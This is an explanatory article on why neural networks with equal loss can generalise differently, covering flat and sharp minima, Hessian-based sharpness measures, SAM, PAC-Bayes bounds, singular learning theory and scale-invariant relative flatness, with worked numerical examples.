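# Flat loss minima and transfer: why networks with the same loss generalise differently

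## What does it mean for a network to sit in a flat or a sharp minimum?

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's weights at which the network makes few errors and continues to do so when the weights change slightly. At a sharp minimum, the same slight changes cause many more errors. The distinction dates from the 1990s and is relevant to why two networks can have the same loss, the number that training tries to lower, yet differ in how well they handle new data or new tasks. One explanation is that the better network computes its answers with a shared circuit, while the worse one stores each answer separately. The shared circuit would keep working after small changes to the weights, so the better network would sit in a flatter minimum. This explanation combines several claims, and separating them requires some terminology and a little calculus.

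### Weights, loss and ties

A neural network is a large formula that turns input numbers, such as the pixels of an image or codes for the words of a sentence, into a prediction by passing them through layers of simple units called neurons. The weights are the adjustable numbers in the formula. A small network has thousands of them and a large language model has billions. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss on one word is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.11 when p is 0.9.

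One can picture the loss as height above a map with one dimension for each weight. A minimum is a point from which no small step leads downhill, and large networks have many minima of equal height. Some are equal for trivial reasons. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on as it is, so doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out has no effect on the function either. Huang and Deng (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that such symmetries, together with the surplus of weights in a large network, typically join the best settings into connected families, which resemble valleys more than isolated pits.

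Other ties in loss matter more, because the tied networks reach their answers differently. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, builds two networks with zero training loss for a toy problem in which each input is a list of +1s and −1s and the right answer is the product of the first two numbers. One network has a neuron for every training example, and each neuron fires only on its own example, so the network outputs zero for any list outside the training set. The other needs only four neurons, one for each combination of signs in the first two places, and is right on every possible list.

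The network with one neuron per example is a memorising solution, meaning that its weights fit the training examples one by one, without a rule that extends to new ones. The four neurons form a relational circuit, a part of the network that computes the answer from relations among parts of the input. In this case the relation is whether two signs agree, so the same circuit works for many inputs.

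A solution is distributed if it relies on many weights or units, none of them indispensable. This property is independent of whether the solution is a relational circuit or a set of memorised answers. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) studies an artificial language whose sentences contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a model that must fill in one hidden bracket. Two neurons that compare the counts can do this perfectly, but removing either would severely damage performance. A large set of neurons with random weights can also do it, if the model combines their outputs in the right proportions. Liu and colleagues class this second solution as memorising, even though it is distributed, because none of the random features tracks the bracket count.

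### Measuring curvature

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so what happens nearby depends on how fast the slope changes. The Hessian, H, is the table of all these second derivatives: the entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. For a small change δ to the weights w,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ½ δᵀHδ.

Strictly, the formula also needs a term for the slope, since training rarely stops exactly at a minimum. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, drop this term for language models, reasoning that long pretraining leaves the slope small. The approximation also fails for large changes, and the size at which it fails differs between networks.

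The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature along it. A step of length r from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about λr²/2. A model with a billion weights has a billion eigenvalues, so researchers reduce them to single numbers such as the trace and the top eigenvalue. The trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the eigenvalues, which gives the total curvature over all directions. The top eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta, 2026) summarises measurements on trained networks, which typically show many eigenvalues near zero and a few large ones.

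Flatness is separate from depth, which is how low the loss gets. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* that computing each update from a small batch of text led to wider basins, while using a large batch led to deeper ones. Measuring the effect of flatness alone therefore requires a matched-loss comparison, which includes only models with the same pretraining loss.

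### Random damage and worst-case damage

The trace has a direct meaning in terms of robustness. Add independent random noise to every weight, with mean zero and variance s². Written out, the term δᵀHδ is a sum of products Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs of weights. When i and j differ, the two pieces of noise are independent and their product averages to zero. When i and j are the same weight, δᵢ² averages to s². Only the diagonal of the Hessian survives, and the diagonal adds up to the trace:

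expected rise in loss ≈ (s²/2) × Tr(H).

*Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) tests the formula on real networks. It averages the rise in loss over 100 random draws of noise and finds that the trace predicts this average well at various noise levels.

A network with only two weights could have two minima of equal loss, one with Hessian eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 and the other with 2 and 2. Adding random noise with standard deviation s to each weight raises the loss by an expected s²/2 times the sum of the eigenvalues. With s = 0.1, the expected rise is 0.005 × 10.1 = 0.0505 at the first minimum and 0.005 × 4 = 0.02 at the second. The second is therefore flatter by this measure, even though the loss at the first hardly changes along one direction.

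Now suppose an adversary chooses the direction of a change of fixed length r. The adversary moves the weights entirely along the steepest direction, so the loss rises by r²/2 times the top eigenvalue and the other eigenvalues have no effect. To compare this with the random noise above, we set r² to 0.02, the noise's average squared length (two weights, each with variance 0.01). A third minimum, with eigenvalues 3 and 0.1, shows why the choice of measure matters.

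| Eigenvalues | Trace | Expected rise, random noise | Rise, worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.0505 | 0.10 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 and 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.0155 | 0.03 |

The minimum in the bottom row is the flattest of the three when measured by the trace, but the one in the middle row is the flattest when measured by the top eigenvalue. The two measures disagree only slightly with two weights, but they can disagree enormously in a large network. For example, a million directions with curvature 0.001 each would add 1,000 to the trace without raising the top eigenvalue.

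Researchers also measure sharpness without computing a Hessian. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) defines average-case sharpness as the mean rise in loss when random noise of a chosen size is added to the weights, and worst-case sharpness as the largest rise within a chosen distance of them. Wen, Ma and Li proved in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) that, as the noise size and distance shrink, penalising average-case sharpness favours minima where the Hessian has a small trace, while penalising worst-case sharpness favours minima where its top eigenvalue is small.

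Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the most common tool in this field, is a training method that seeks flatter minima by lowering the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights. Finding the true worst setting takes too much computation, so SAM takes one short step in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The kind of flatness SAM produces depends on how many examples each step uses. Wen and colleagues showed that it reduces the Hessian's top eigenvalue when every step uses the whole training set, and the Hessian's trace when every step uses a single example.

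Flatness can also be measured along a single direction. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, moves the weights along one path. Watts and colleagues point out that the harm to earlier abilities then depends on how far the weights move and on the curvature along that path, which is uᵀHu/‖u‖² for a move u. A minimum could be sharp by both the trace and the top eigenvalue and still be flat in the direction fine-tuning takes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) showed that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change all of these measures without changing any of the network's outputs.

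### One example or all of them

The loss is an average over examples, so its Hessian is too. This has led to some confusion about whether memorisation is sharp or flat.

If a network stores the answer to a memorised example in a few dedicated weights, a small change to those weights sharply raises the loss on that example, so its loss has high curvature in those directions. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies that found this. But it reports that when the loss is averaged over many examples, memorised content has lower curvature than shared mechanisms. Changing the dedicated weights hurts only one example in thousands, so the average barely moves, while changing a mechanism that every example relies on hurts all of them. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language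 account of the same work, places memorised content in the low-curvature directions and shared computation in those with moderate curvature.

Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 examples. Each example's loss has curvature 10 along a private direction that affects no other example, and curvature 1 along a direction that all the examples share. In the average loss, each private direction has curvature 10/1,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of the shared direction's. But together the 1,000 private directions add 10 to the trace, while the shared direction adds 1. So someone who measures each direction separately will call memorisation flat, but someone who adds up the curvatures may call the same network sharp because of it.

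People who study large models generally have to approximate the Hessian, and Merullo and colleagues did so with the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much a network's output probabilities change when its weights change. To compute it, one draws answers from the model's own predictions, takes the gradient g of the log-probability of each, and averages the products ggᵀ. Liu and colleagues note that the Fisher information equals the Hessian when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Otherwise it is an approximation, and Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) show in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that it improves as the model's errors shrink. They also warn against a popular shortcut, the "empirical Fisher", which uses the answers in the training data instead of the model's own draws and need not track curvature at all.

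### Two ways to be better

The generalisation gap is the difference between the loss on training data and the loss on new data of the same kind. Harwani's network with one neuron per example has a large gap because it handles its training lists perfectly but fails on the rest. Transfer is performance on a task other than the one the network trained on. Researchers measure it after fine-tuning, or by training a simple classifier on the network's internal features without changing the network.

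A theory of how flatness narrows the gap between training and test performance does not automatically explain transfer. Liu and colleagues stress that a language model trained on a huge body of text does nearly as well on new text as on its training text, so the gap is already small. If flatter language models are better, the benefit must lie elsewhere, and Liu and colleagues looked for it in transfer.

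The generalisation gap closes especially clearly in grokking, where a network first fits its training data without generalising, then begins to generalise after much more training. The standard examples are small networks learning arithmetic with remainders. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the network moves from a memorising solution to one that is slower to learn but produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. If so, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero during training, could cause the change without flatness playing any part.

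### The explanation in three links

With these terms in place, the explanation comes apart into three claims.

1. Relational circuits tolerate small changes to the weights that would break memorised answers. This is a claim about mechanism, and it is not obvious, since a circuit that serves every input is also something whose failure spoils every answer.
2. That tolerance shows up as flatness. Given two networks with the same loss, the one that relies on relational circuits should have the smaller trace, or the smaller top eigenvalue, or less curvature along some path that matters, and a test has to say which.
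3. Flatness brings generalisation or transfer. For this to hold, making a network flatter has to make it better. A correlation between the two is weaker evidence, because something else, such as small weights, could produce both.

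## Why might a flatter minimum generalise better?

The link between flatness and better performance on new data has the longest history of the three. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, date the idea to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1997 paper *Flat Minima*, while Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, trace it to David Wolpert's 1993 work. Three arguments now support this link, based on the length of a message, the effect of noise and the volume of a region. They rely on nearly the same quantity, and none depends on curvature alone.

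### Fewer bits per weight

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument concerns how many bits it takes to record a network's weights. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, and the loss stays low as long as the weight is within 0.01 of its trained value. Recording the weight then means picking one of 100 intervals, which takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. If the weight can be off by 0.1, ten intervals are enough, and recording it takes about 3.3 bits. Huang and Deng's version of the intuition is that a function that does not need precise weights is in effect less complex.

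A short description makes overfitting less likely because there are few short descriptions. Suppose 2,000 yes-or-no training labels were coin flips. Any given network would match them all with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ networks with 1,000-bit descriptions, so the chance that any of them matches is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If a network with a 1,000-bit description fits 2,000 real labels, it has almost certainly learned a pattern.

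This reasoning requires a code fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, one could assign the shortest description to whichever network fit the data. The description length also depends on a weight's range relative to its tolerance, so a weight with twice the range and twice the tolerance takes the same number of bits. Descriptions of large networks are usually too long for the counting argument to help. Fifty thousand labels with ten equally likely classes contain about 166,000 bits, whereas a million weights at 3.3 bits each take 3.3 million.

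### A guarantee for noisy weights

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory gives a related argument as a theorem. It uses two probability distributions over the weights, a prior P that must not depend on the training data and a posterior Q that may depend on them in any way. In the simplest version, P is a Gaussian centred at zero and Q is a Gaussian centred at the trained weights w, so sampling from Q adds random noise to the trained weights.

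The theorem applies to any loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, and to n training examples drawn independently from the same source as the test data. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019) states a version that implies the following. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

average test loss ≤ average training loss + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)].

Both averages are over the noise in the weights. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derives the general formula for two Gaussians. When both have the same standard deviation s in every weight and the prior is centred at zero, the formula reduces to ‖w‖²/(2s²).

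Suppose a network has a squared weight norm of 100 and is trained on 50,000 examples, and we accept a 5% chance that the bound fails. If the noise level s is fixed in advance at 0.1, the divergence is 100/0.02 = 5,000. The logarithm adds about 9, so the extra term is √(5,009/100,000) ≈ 0.22. If s is fixed at 0.05 instead, the divergence is 20,000 and the extra term is about 0.45. A network that can tolerate more noise therefore gets a better guarantee.

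Curvature enters through the other term, the training loss averaged over the noise, which rises by about (s²/2) × Tr(H). Suppose two networks have this same norm and almost no training loss, but one has a trace of 10 and the other a trace of 100. Their guarantees are:

| Trace | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27 | 0.01 + 0.45 = 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.50 + 0.22 = 0.72 | 0.13 + 0.45 = 0.57 |

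The sharper network does best with the smaller noise, but even then its guarantee is about twice as bad as the flatter network's.

The weight norm matters as much as the noise. A network with squared norm 400 and noise 0.1 also has a divergence of 20,000, so its penalty is 0.45 however flat it is. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore conclude in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) that low sharpness cannot ensure generalisation without some control on the norm. In their experiments on small photographs, several norm-based measures, adjusted for the scale of the network's outputs, were higher for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true ones. Relative flatness, a later measure, combines curvature and weight size in one number.

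If the noise level is chosen after seeing the results, the bound has to account for that choice. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) does this by spreading the permitted failure probability over a grid of possible priors. Trying two values, as in the table, adds only ln 2 ≈ 0.7 to the divergence. Keeping the prior's noise at 0.1 while shrinking the posterior's to 0.05 adds much more, about 0.318 for every weight. With a million weights that comes to about 318,000, which pushes the bound above 1 and makes it useless.

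Another limitation is that the theorem covers the noisy network, but people use the one without noise. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which introduced SAM, extends the result to the network without noise by assuming that Gaussian noise does not lower the test error, which is plausible at the end of training. A worse upper bound also doesn't show that a network is worse. According to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from held-out test data.

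### The volume of a basin

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) treats bounding the description length as equivalent to bounding the two main parts of a PAC-Bayes bound, the expected training loss and the divergence from the prior. A third argument, based on volume, is connected to these two. If the posterior is the prior restricted to a low-loss region, the divergence is −ln of the share of the prior that lies in that region, so a larger region takes less information to specify.

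In Bayesian learning, this volume affects which solution the data favour. Each setting of the weights gets a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is the average loss per example. Adding up these contributions over a whole basin and taking −ln of the total gives the basin's free energy. The lower the free energy, the more probability the basin receives. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives an approximation for large n:

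free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a local version of the learning coefficient, λ, as a complexity measure for neural networks. It describes how quickly the low-loss region around a solution shrinks as the limit on the loss tightens. If V(ε) is the volume of the region where the loss is within ε of the minimum, then V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε, apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

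At an ordinary minimum, the loss rises quadratically in every direction. Along a direction with curvature h, the loss stays below ε within a distance of √(2ε/h) of the minimum. Cutting ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the region tenfold in each of the d directions, so its volume falls by a factor of 10^d, which is 100^(d/2). Therefore λ = d/2, half the number of weights.

A direction along which the loss does not change adds nothing to λ, because the region does not shrink along it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, gives the example of a loss that depends on ten weights only through a sum of eight squares. The loss does not change along the other two directions, so λ is 8/2 = 4 instead of 5. Having such directions is called degeneracy. It differs from low curvature, since 0.001w² and 1,000w² both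 give λ = ½. An advantage of λ over the Hessian is that it stays the same when the weights of a ReLU network are rescaled.

Suppose two basins have equal loss on 100,000 examples, but λ is 50 in one and 80 in the other. Their free energies differ by 30 × ln 100,000 ≈ 345 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit), which favours the simpler basin by odds of about 10¹⁵⁰ to 1. The more complex basin would cancel this advantage if its loss were lower by only 345/100,000, or about 0.0035 nats per example.

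The approximation drops the terms that contain the curvature because they do not grow with n, but they can still be large. At an ordinary minimum, raising the curvature a hundredfold in 100 directions adds ½ × 100 × ln 100 ≈ 230 nats, which is not negligible beside 345. This term depends on the product of the eigenvalues, while the trace is their sum, so the two can rank minima differently. With two weights, the low-loss region around a minimum with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 has twice the area of the region around one with eigenvalues 2 and 2, although the first minimum has the larger trace. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the local volume directly rather than relying on the exponent alone.

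There is evidence that λ measures something that loss does not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work in which λ distinguished models trained in different ways even though their training losses were similar. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that λ appears in the length of a suitable two-part code for a network, so more degenerate networks can be encoded in fewer bits.

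The argument is weaker as an account of ordinary training. It describes how a Bayesian's beliefs change as data accumulate, whereas training follows one path through the weights on a fixed data set. Murfet says that applying the Bayesian conclusions to training is not rigorously justified, and that their relevance to very large models remains unclear. The theory also defines λ by the average loss over all possible data, and a memorising network and a generalising one have different losses by that measure. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) applies λ to a fixed training set to study grokking, and treats when training moves between basins as a separate question.

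### Flattest networks that memorise

These arguments leave open whether a network with the lowest possible sharpness can still generalise poorly. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) examined this in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, using two-layer ReLU networks and the earlier toy problem of multiplying the first two signs in a list. They measured sharpness by the trace, used squared error, and considered only networks that fit the training set exactly. Their experiments used SAM with one example per step, the version that reduces the trace.

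The results depended on small details of the architecture. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's activity using its typical size over a batch of examples. Layer normalisation rescales the activity of a whole layer separately for each example. Wen and colleagues used simplified versions of both normalisation methods.

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
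|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, including nearly flattest ones | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

For networks without bias, the theorem needs the number of examples n to grow slightly faster than the input length d, and the test loss then falls roughly as d/n. The proof shows that the flattest networks have small weights, meaning that the product of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights is bounded. The condition in the batch normalisation theorem is stricter. The training set must contain all four sign combinations of the first two inputs for each setting of the other inputs that it includes, and those settings must be varied enough. SAM did well without this condition, using 100 examples with 30 inputs each. The four largest neurons in the trained network responded almost entirely to the first two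 inputs, so the flat solution here was a relational circuit.

With a bias added, flatness no longer implies good generalisation, as a short calculation shows. When a network fits its training data exactly, the trace is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training examples. Suppose the network has d inputs and one neuron is active on an example, with activity a and outgoing weight v, so that va is the answer, +1 or −1. Counting the bias as a weight on a constant input of 1, the gradient's squared length is a² + v²(d + 1). Since |va| = 1, this is at least 2√(d + 1), and Wen and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when several neurons are active. The smallest possible trace is therefore 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3 for 30 inputs.

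The four-neuron circuit reaches this minimum, but so does a memorising network with one neuron per training example, because the calculation doesn't depend on how many examples each neuron responds to. When trained on 100 of about a billion possible inputs, the memorising network is wrong on practically all the rest. Constructing it requires every training input to be a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains them all, which is always true for lists of +1s and −1s.

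So the flattest networks can include both networks that generalise and networks that memorise, and the trace does not distinguish between them. In the experiments with bias, SAM reached a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse. The layer normalisation result is harder to explain by flatness. A flattest memorising network exists in that case too, yet SAM found a network that generalised almost perfectly, so something besides low sharpness must have affected which solution it reached. These results are for very small networks, and Wen and colleagues do not claim that they carry over to large ones.

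### Failure on a convex loss

These failures can occur even without the complicated loss surfaces of neural networks. Schliserman and colleagues (ICML 2026) found the same problem in stochastic convex optimisation, where the loss on each example is convex, meaning that it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. They also assume that the loss is smooth and non-negative, and they use a very strong notion of flatness, which requires the loss to be exactly zero everywhere within some distance ρ of the solution.

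Schliserman and colleagues adapt an older construction in which each example is a list of 2ⁿ switches, where n is the number of training examples. Each switch is on or off at random, and the loss on an example penalises a large weight only if its switch is on. There is about a 63% chance that at least one switch is off in every training example. The weight for that switch can then be large without raising the training loss, but it raises the loss on new examples where the switch is on. Schliserman and colleagues modify the loss so that this bad solution is perfectly flat. They prove that, with probability at least one half, the same training loss also has a sharp minimum with the best possible loss on new data.

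This does not contradict PAC-Bayes, because a region can be wide in every direction and still occupy a tiny share of the prior when there are many weights. Here the number of weights is exponential in the number of examples, so 20 examples means about a million weights. If the flat region has radius 0.5, noise with a total length of 0.5 amounts to only about 0.0005 per weight. For a solution with norm 1, the divergence is then about two million, which is far too large for 20 examples to give a useful bound.

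A training algorithm can also converge to a flat minimum that generalises badly. Schliserman and colleagues showed this for a form of gradient descent that finds the exact worst nearby parameter values at each step. They also showed that SAM can settle at a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists, and that it can generalise badly where ordinary gradient descent generalises optimally. These are worst-case results for specially built losses and particular step sizes. The example in the main theorem also has flat minima that generalise well, and it remains open whether all of a loss's flat minima can generalise badly.

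### Small weights against flat minima

In another ICML 2026 paper, Matveev and colleagues studied what happens when favouring flatness and favouring small weights lead to different solutions. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, can generally settle only where the Hessian's top eigenvalue is at most 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1, for instance, that limit is 20. Larger learning rates therefore force flatter solutions, while very small ones tend to favour small weights when training starts near zero.

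They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent to a fixed training loss, mostly on 5,000 images of handwritten digits or small photographs. Up to a critical learning rate, the final sharpness and norm hardly changed. Beyond it, sharpness fell and the norm tended to rise. The solutions with the smallest norm never had the lowest test error. On the digits with squared error, the best results came at intermediate learning rates. This pattern was weaker on photographs with a different loss and absent on photographs with squared error.

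The theorem covers a much simpler model, with outputs of the form w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ + … and a single training example whose inputs are all positive. Among the solutions that fit the example exactly, the one with the smallest norm uses only the largest input, and the flattest uses only the smallest input. Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂ and the training example has inputs 1 and 3, so its target is 4. Three solutions with zero training loss compare as follows, where test error is the average squared error on new inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian.

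| Solution | w₁² and w₂² | Squared norm | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | 0 and 4/3 | 1.33 | 48 | 1.11 |
| True rule | 1 and 1 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| Flattest | 4 and 0 | 4 | 16 | 10 |

With one example, the Hessian at zero loss has a single non-zero eigenvalue, so the trace and the top eigenvalue are equal and the choice between them cannot explain the result. The best solution lies between the two extremes, and the flattest is the worst of the three. This ranking does not always hold. In a similar model for classification, Matveev and colleagues found that minimising sharpness generalised better than minimising the norm.

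### When the flattest networks do generalise

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) report a more favourable result in *Flatness and Generalization*. They study two-layer networks without bias terms that learn a multi-index model, in which the output depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. The inputs are Gaussian, and the number of examples equals the input dimension. The units must be ReLUs or similar functions, for which multiplying the input by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor.

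Vardhan and colleagues compare each network at its flattest rescaling to remove the effect of rescaling on the trace. For ReLU units whose incoming weights have length 1, the trace is then proportional to √d times the sum of the absolute outgoing weights. Flatness at this rescaling therefore measures weight size, much as it did in the proof by Wen and colleagues for networks without bias.

Vardhan and colleagues prove that networks whose neurons point away from the relevant directions cannot be as flat as the flattest networks. For ReLU units, their trace is larger by a factor of order √n for n examples, or about 100 when n is 10,000. A further theorem shows that the flattest networks generalise, under stronger assumptions. The target function must be a sum of functions that each depend on one direction, and a network of the same type must be able to approximate it very closely. The network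 needs at least twice as many neurons as there are examples, and the labels must be almost free of noise. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 neurons, and ignoring constants, the noise must be below about 0.00007 when the signal is of order 1, and smaller still for the test loss to fall quickly as n grows.

The experiments by Vardhan and colleagues fit the theory in most cases. With 500 examples and 5,000 neurons, the flattest networks generalised when the target was a sum of five functions, each depending on one direction of the input. The flattest ReLU networks failed to generalise when the target depended on a single direction, which Vardhan and colleagues attribute to a violated assumption. The flattest networks also failed on a problem that depended on 50 directions, which the theorem does not cover.

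Vardhan and colleagues argue that the earlier counterexamples depend on discrete inputs, such as lists of +1s and −1s, and that their theorems extend to networks with bias. This argument is doubtful for Wen and colleagues' counterexample. Its memorising construction requires every training input to be a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In d dimensions, d Gaussian points almost always satisfy this, just as three random points in space almost always form a triangle, so the construction should also work for Gaussian inputs when the network has bias terms. The two papers' results agree for networks without bias, but even there the theorem applies only to the flattest networks, and no known training method is guaranteed to reach them in this setting.

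## Can sharpness be measured reliably, and does it predict test accuracy?

The rescaling that Vardhan and colleagues had to correct for is a problem for most definitions of flatness, as Laurent Dinh and colleagues argued in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Several corrected measures now exist, but the evidence that any of them predicts test accuracy is mixed.

### The same function, fifty times sharper

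A network with a single ReLU unit is enough to show the problem. Its output is f(x) = a·relu(wx), where w is the weight going into the unit and a is the weight coming out. Suppose there is one training example, with input 1 and target 1, and the loss is half the squared error. For positive w,

L = ½(aw − 1)²,

which is zero whenever aw = 1. At any such point the curvature is a² in the direction of w and w² in the direction of a, so the trace is a² + w².

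With a = w = 1, the trace is 2. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing a by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input but raises the trace to 0.01 + 100 = 100.01. The top eigenvalue rises by the same amount, because the Hessian's other eigenvalue is zero at both points.

In larger networks, too, multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α divides the curvatures within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second by α². Dinh and colleagues proved that if the Hessian at a minimum is non-zero, such rescaling can make its top eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the network's function. In deep networks, many eigenvalues can become large at once.

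Measures that don't use the Hessian have similar problems. At a = w = 1, a weight change of length 0.1 raises the loss by at most about 0.01. After the rescaling, a change of that length can set a to zero, so the network always outputs zero and the loss rises to 0.5. Another measure, the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum, is infinite for every minimum because one can rescale a ReLU network indefinitely without changing its loss. By this measure, all minima are equally flat.

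Rescaling shows that a good network can be sharp, but not that every bad network can be as flat as the best ones. It can raise the trace of the one-unit network without limit, but it cannot lower it below 2, because a² + w² is never less than 2aw. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) finds that the flattest minima of the similar function (x₁x₂ − 1)⁴ are the balanced points (1, 1) and (−1, −1). *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) gives a lower limit on sharpness for deep networks without ReLUs, and this limit grows in proportion to depth.

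Other changes of coordinates remove this protection. Weight normalisation, a common technique, writes a neuron's weights as a length multiplied by a direction, and stores the direction as a vector v whose length doesn't affect the network's predictions. Making v ten times longer divides the curvature with respect to v by 100, so a bad network can look arbitrarily flat in those coordinates.

### Weighting curvature by the size of the weights

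A simple fix is to multiply each curvature by the square of its weight before adding them up. For the one-unit network this gives w²a² + a²w², which is 2 before and after the rescaling. The result describes how much the loss rises when each weight changes by a given percentage, and a percentage change does not depend on the weight's scale.

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, developed a version of this idea with a theory behind it. They pick one layer of the network and treat everything before it as a feature extractor, which turns an input x into a list of m features, φ(x). If the layer has a single output, relative flatness is

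κ = ‖w‖² × Tr(H),

where w is the layer's weights and H is the Hessian for those weights only. If the layer has several outputs, w has one row per output, and κ adds up the products ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ × Tr(Hₛₜ) over all pairs of rows s and t. Despite the name, a larger κ means a sharper minimum. In the one-unit network, κ is 1 for either layer, before and after rescaling. Rescaling individual neurons in the feature layer can still change κ, so Petzka and colleagues first standardise the features by how much they vary over the training set.

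The weights appear in the formula because of a simple identity. If a matrix A perturbs the features in proportion to their size, then

w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ.

Changing the features therefore has the same effect as changing the weights in proportion to their size. Petzka and colleagues average over random rotations of the features, scaled by a small number δ, and find that the loss rises by about δ²κ/(2m). A network with a low κ gives nearly the same answers when its features move slightly away from those of a training example.

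Two assumptions connect this to test data. The training examples must be representative, meaning that new examples have features close to those of some training example. The labels must also be locally constant, meaning that the right answer does not change over those short distances, because otherwise a network that keeps giving the same answer would be wrong. Photographs of cats and dogs plausibly satisfy the second assumption, since a slightly different picture of a cat is still a cat. A task whose target varies smoothly with the input does not satisfy it exactly.

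Petzka and colleagues tested the second assumption on artificial data with two classes, drawing 100 data sets of 500 examples at each of several distances between the classes. Relative flatness correlated with the generalisation gap when the classes were far apart. The correlation weakened as the classes moved closer together and disappeared when labels were no longer locally constant.

The representativeness assumption is hard to satisfy when there are many features. The general bound on the gap shrinks as n^(−2/(4+m)), where n is the number of examples and m is the number of features. With 100 features, a hundred times more data would lower the bound by only about 8%. This is a worst case over many possible data distributions, and Petzka and colleagues expect real data to behave much better.

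They also trained LeNet5, a small image-recognition network, to 110 different minima on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the initialisation, learning rate, batch size and training algorithm. Relative flatness correlated with the generalisation gap more strongly than did the trace, the weight norm, a PAC-Bayes measure or the Fisher–Rao norm, which is based on how the loss responds when all the weights grow together. The Fisher–Rao norm is also unaffected by rescaling but had the weakest correlation of the five, so removing the effect of rescaling is not enough to make a measure predictive.

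Relative flatness partly measures weight size. In linear regression with squared error, the Hessian is the same for every setting of the weights, so its trace alone cannot distinguish between solutions. Relative flatness then reduces to a constant times ‖w‖², the penalty that weight decay applies. A correlation between relative flatness and test accuracy could therefore come from small weights, low curvature or both.

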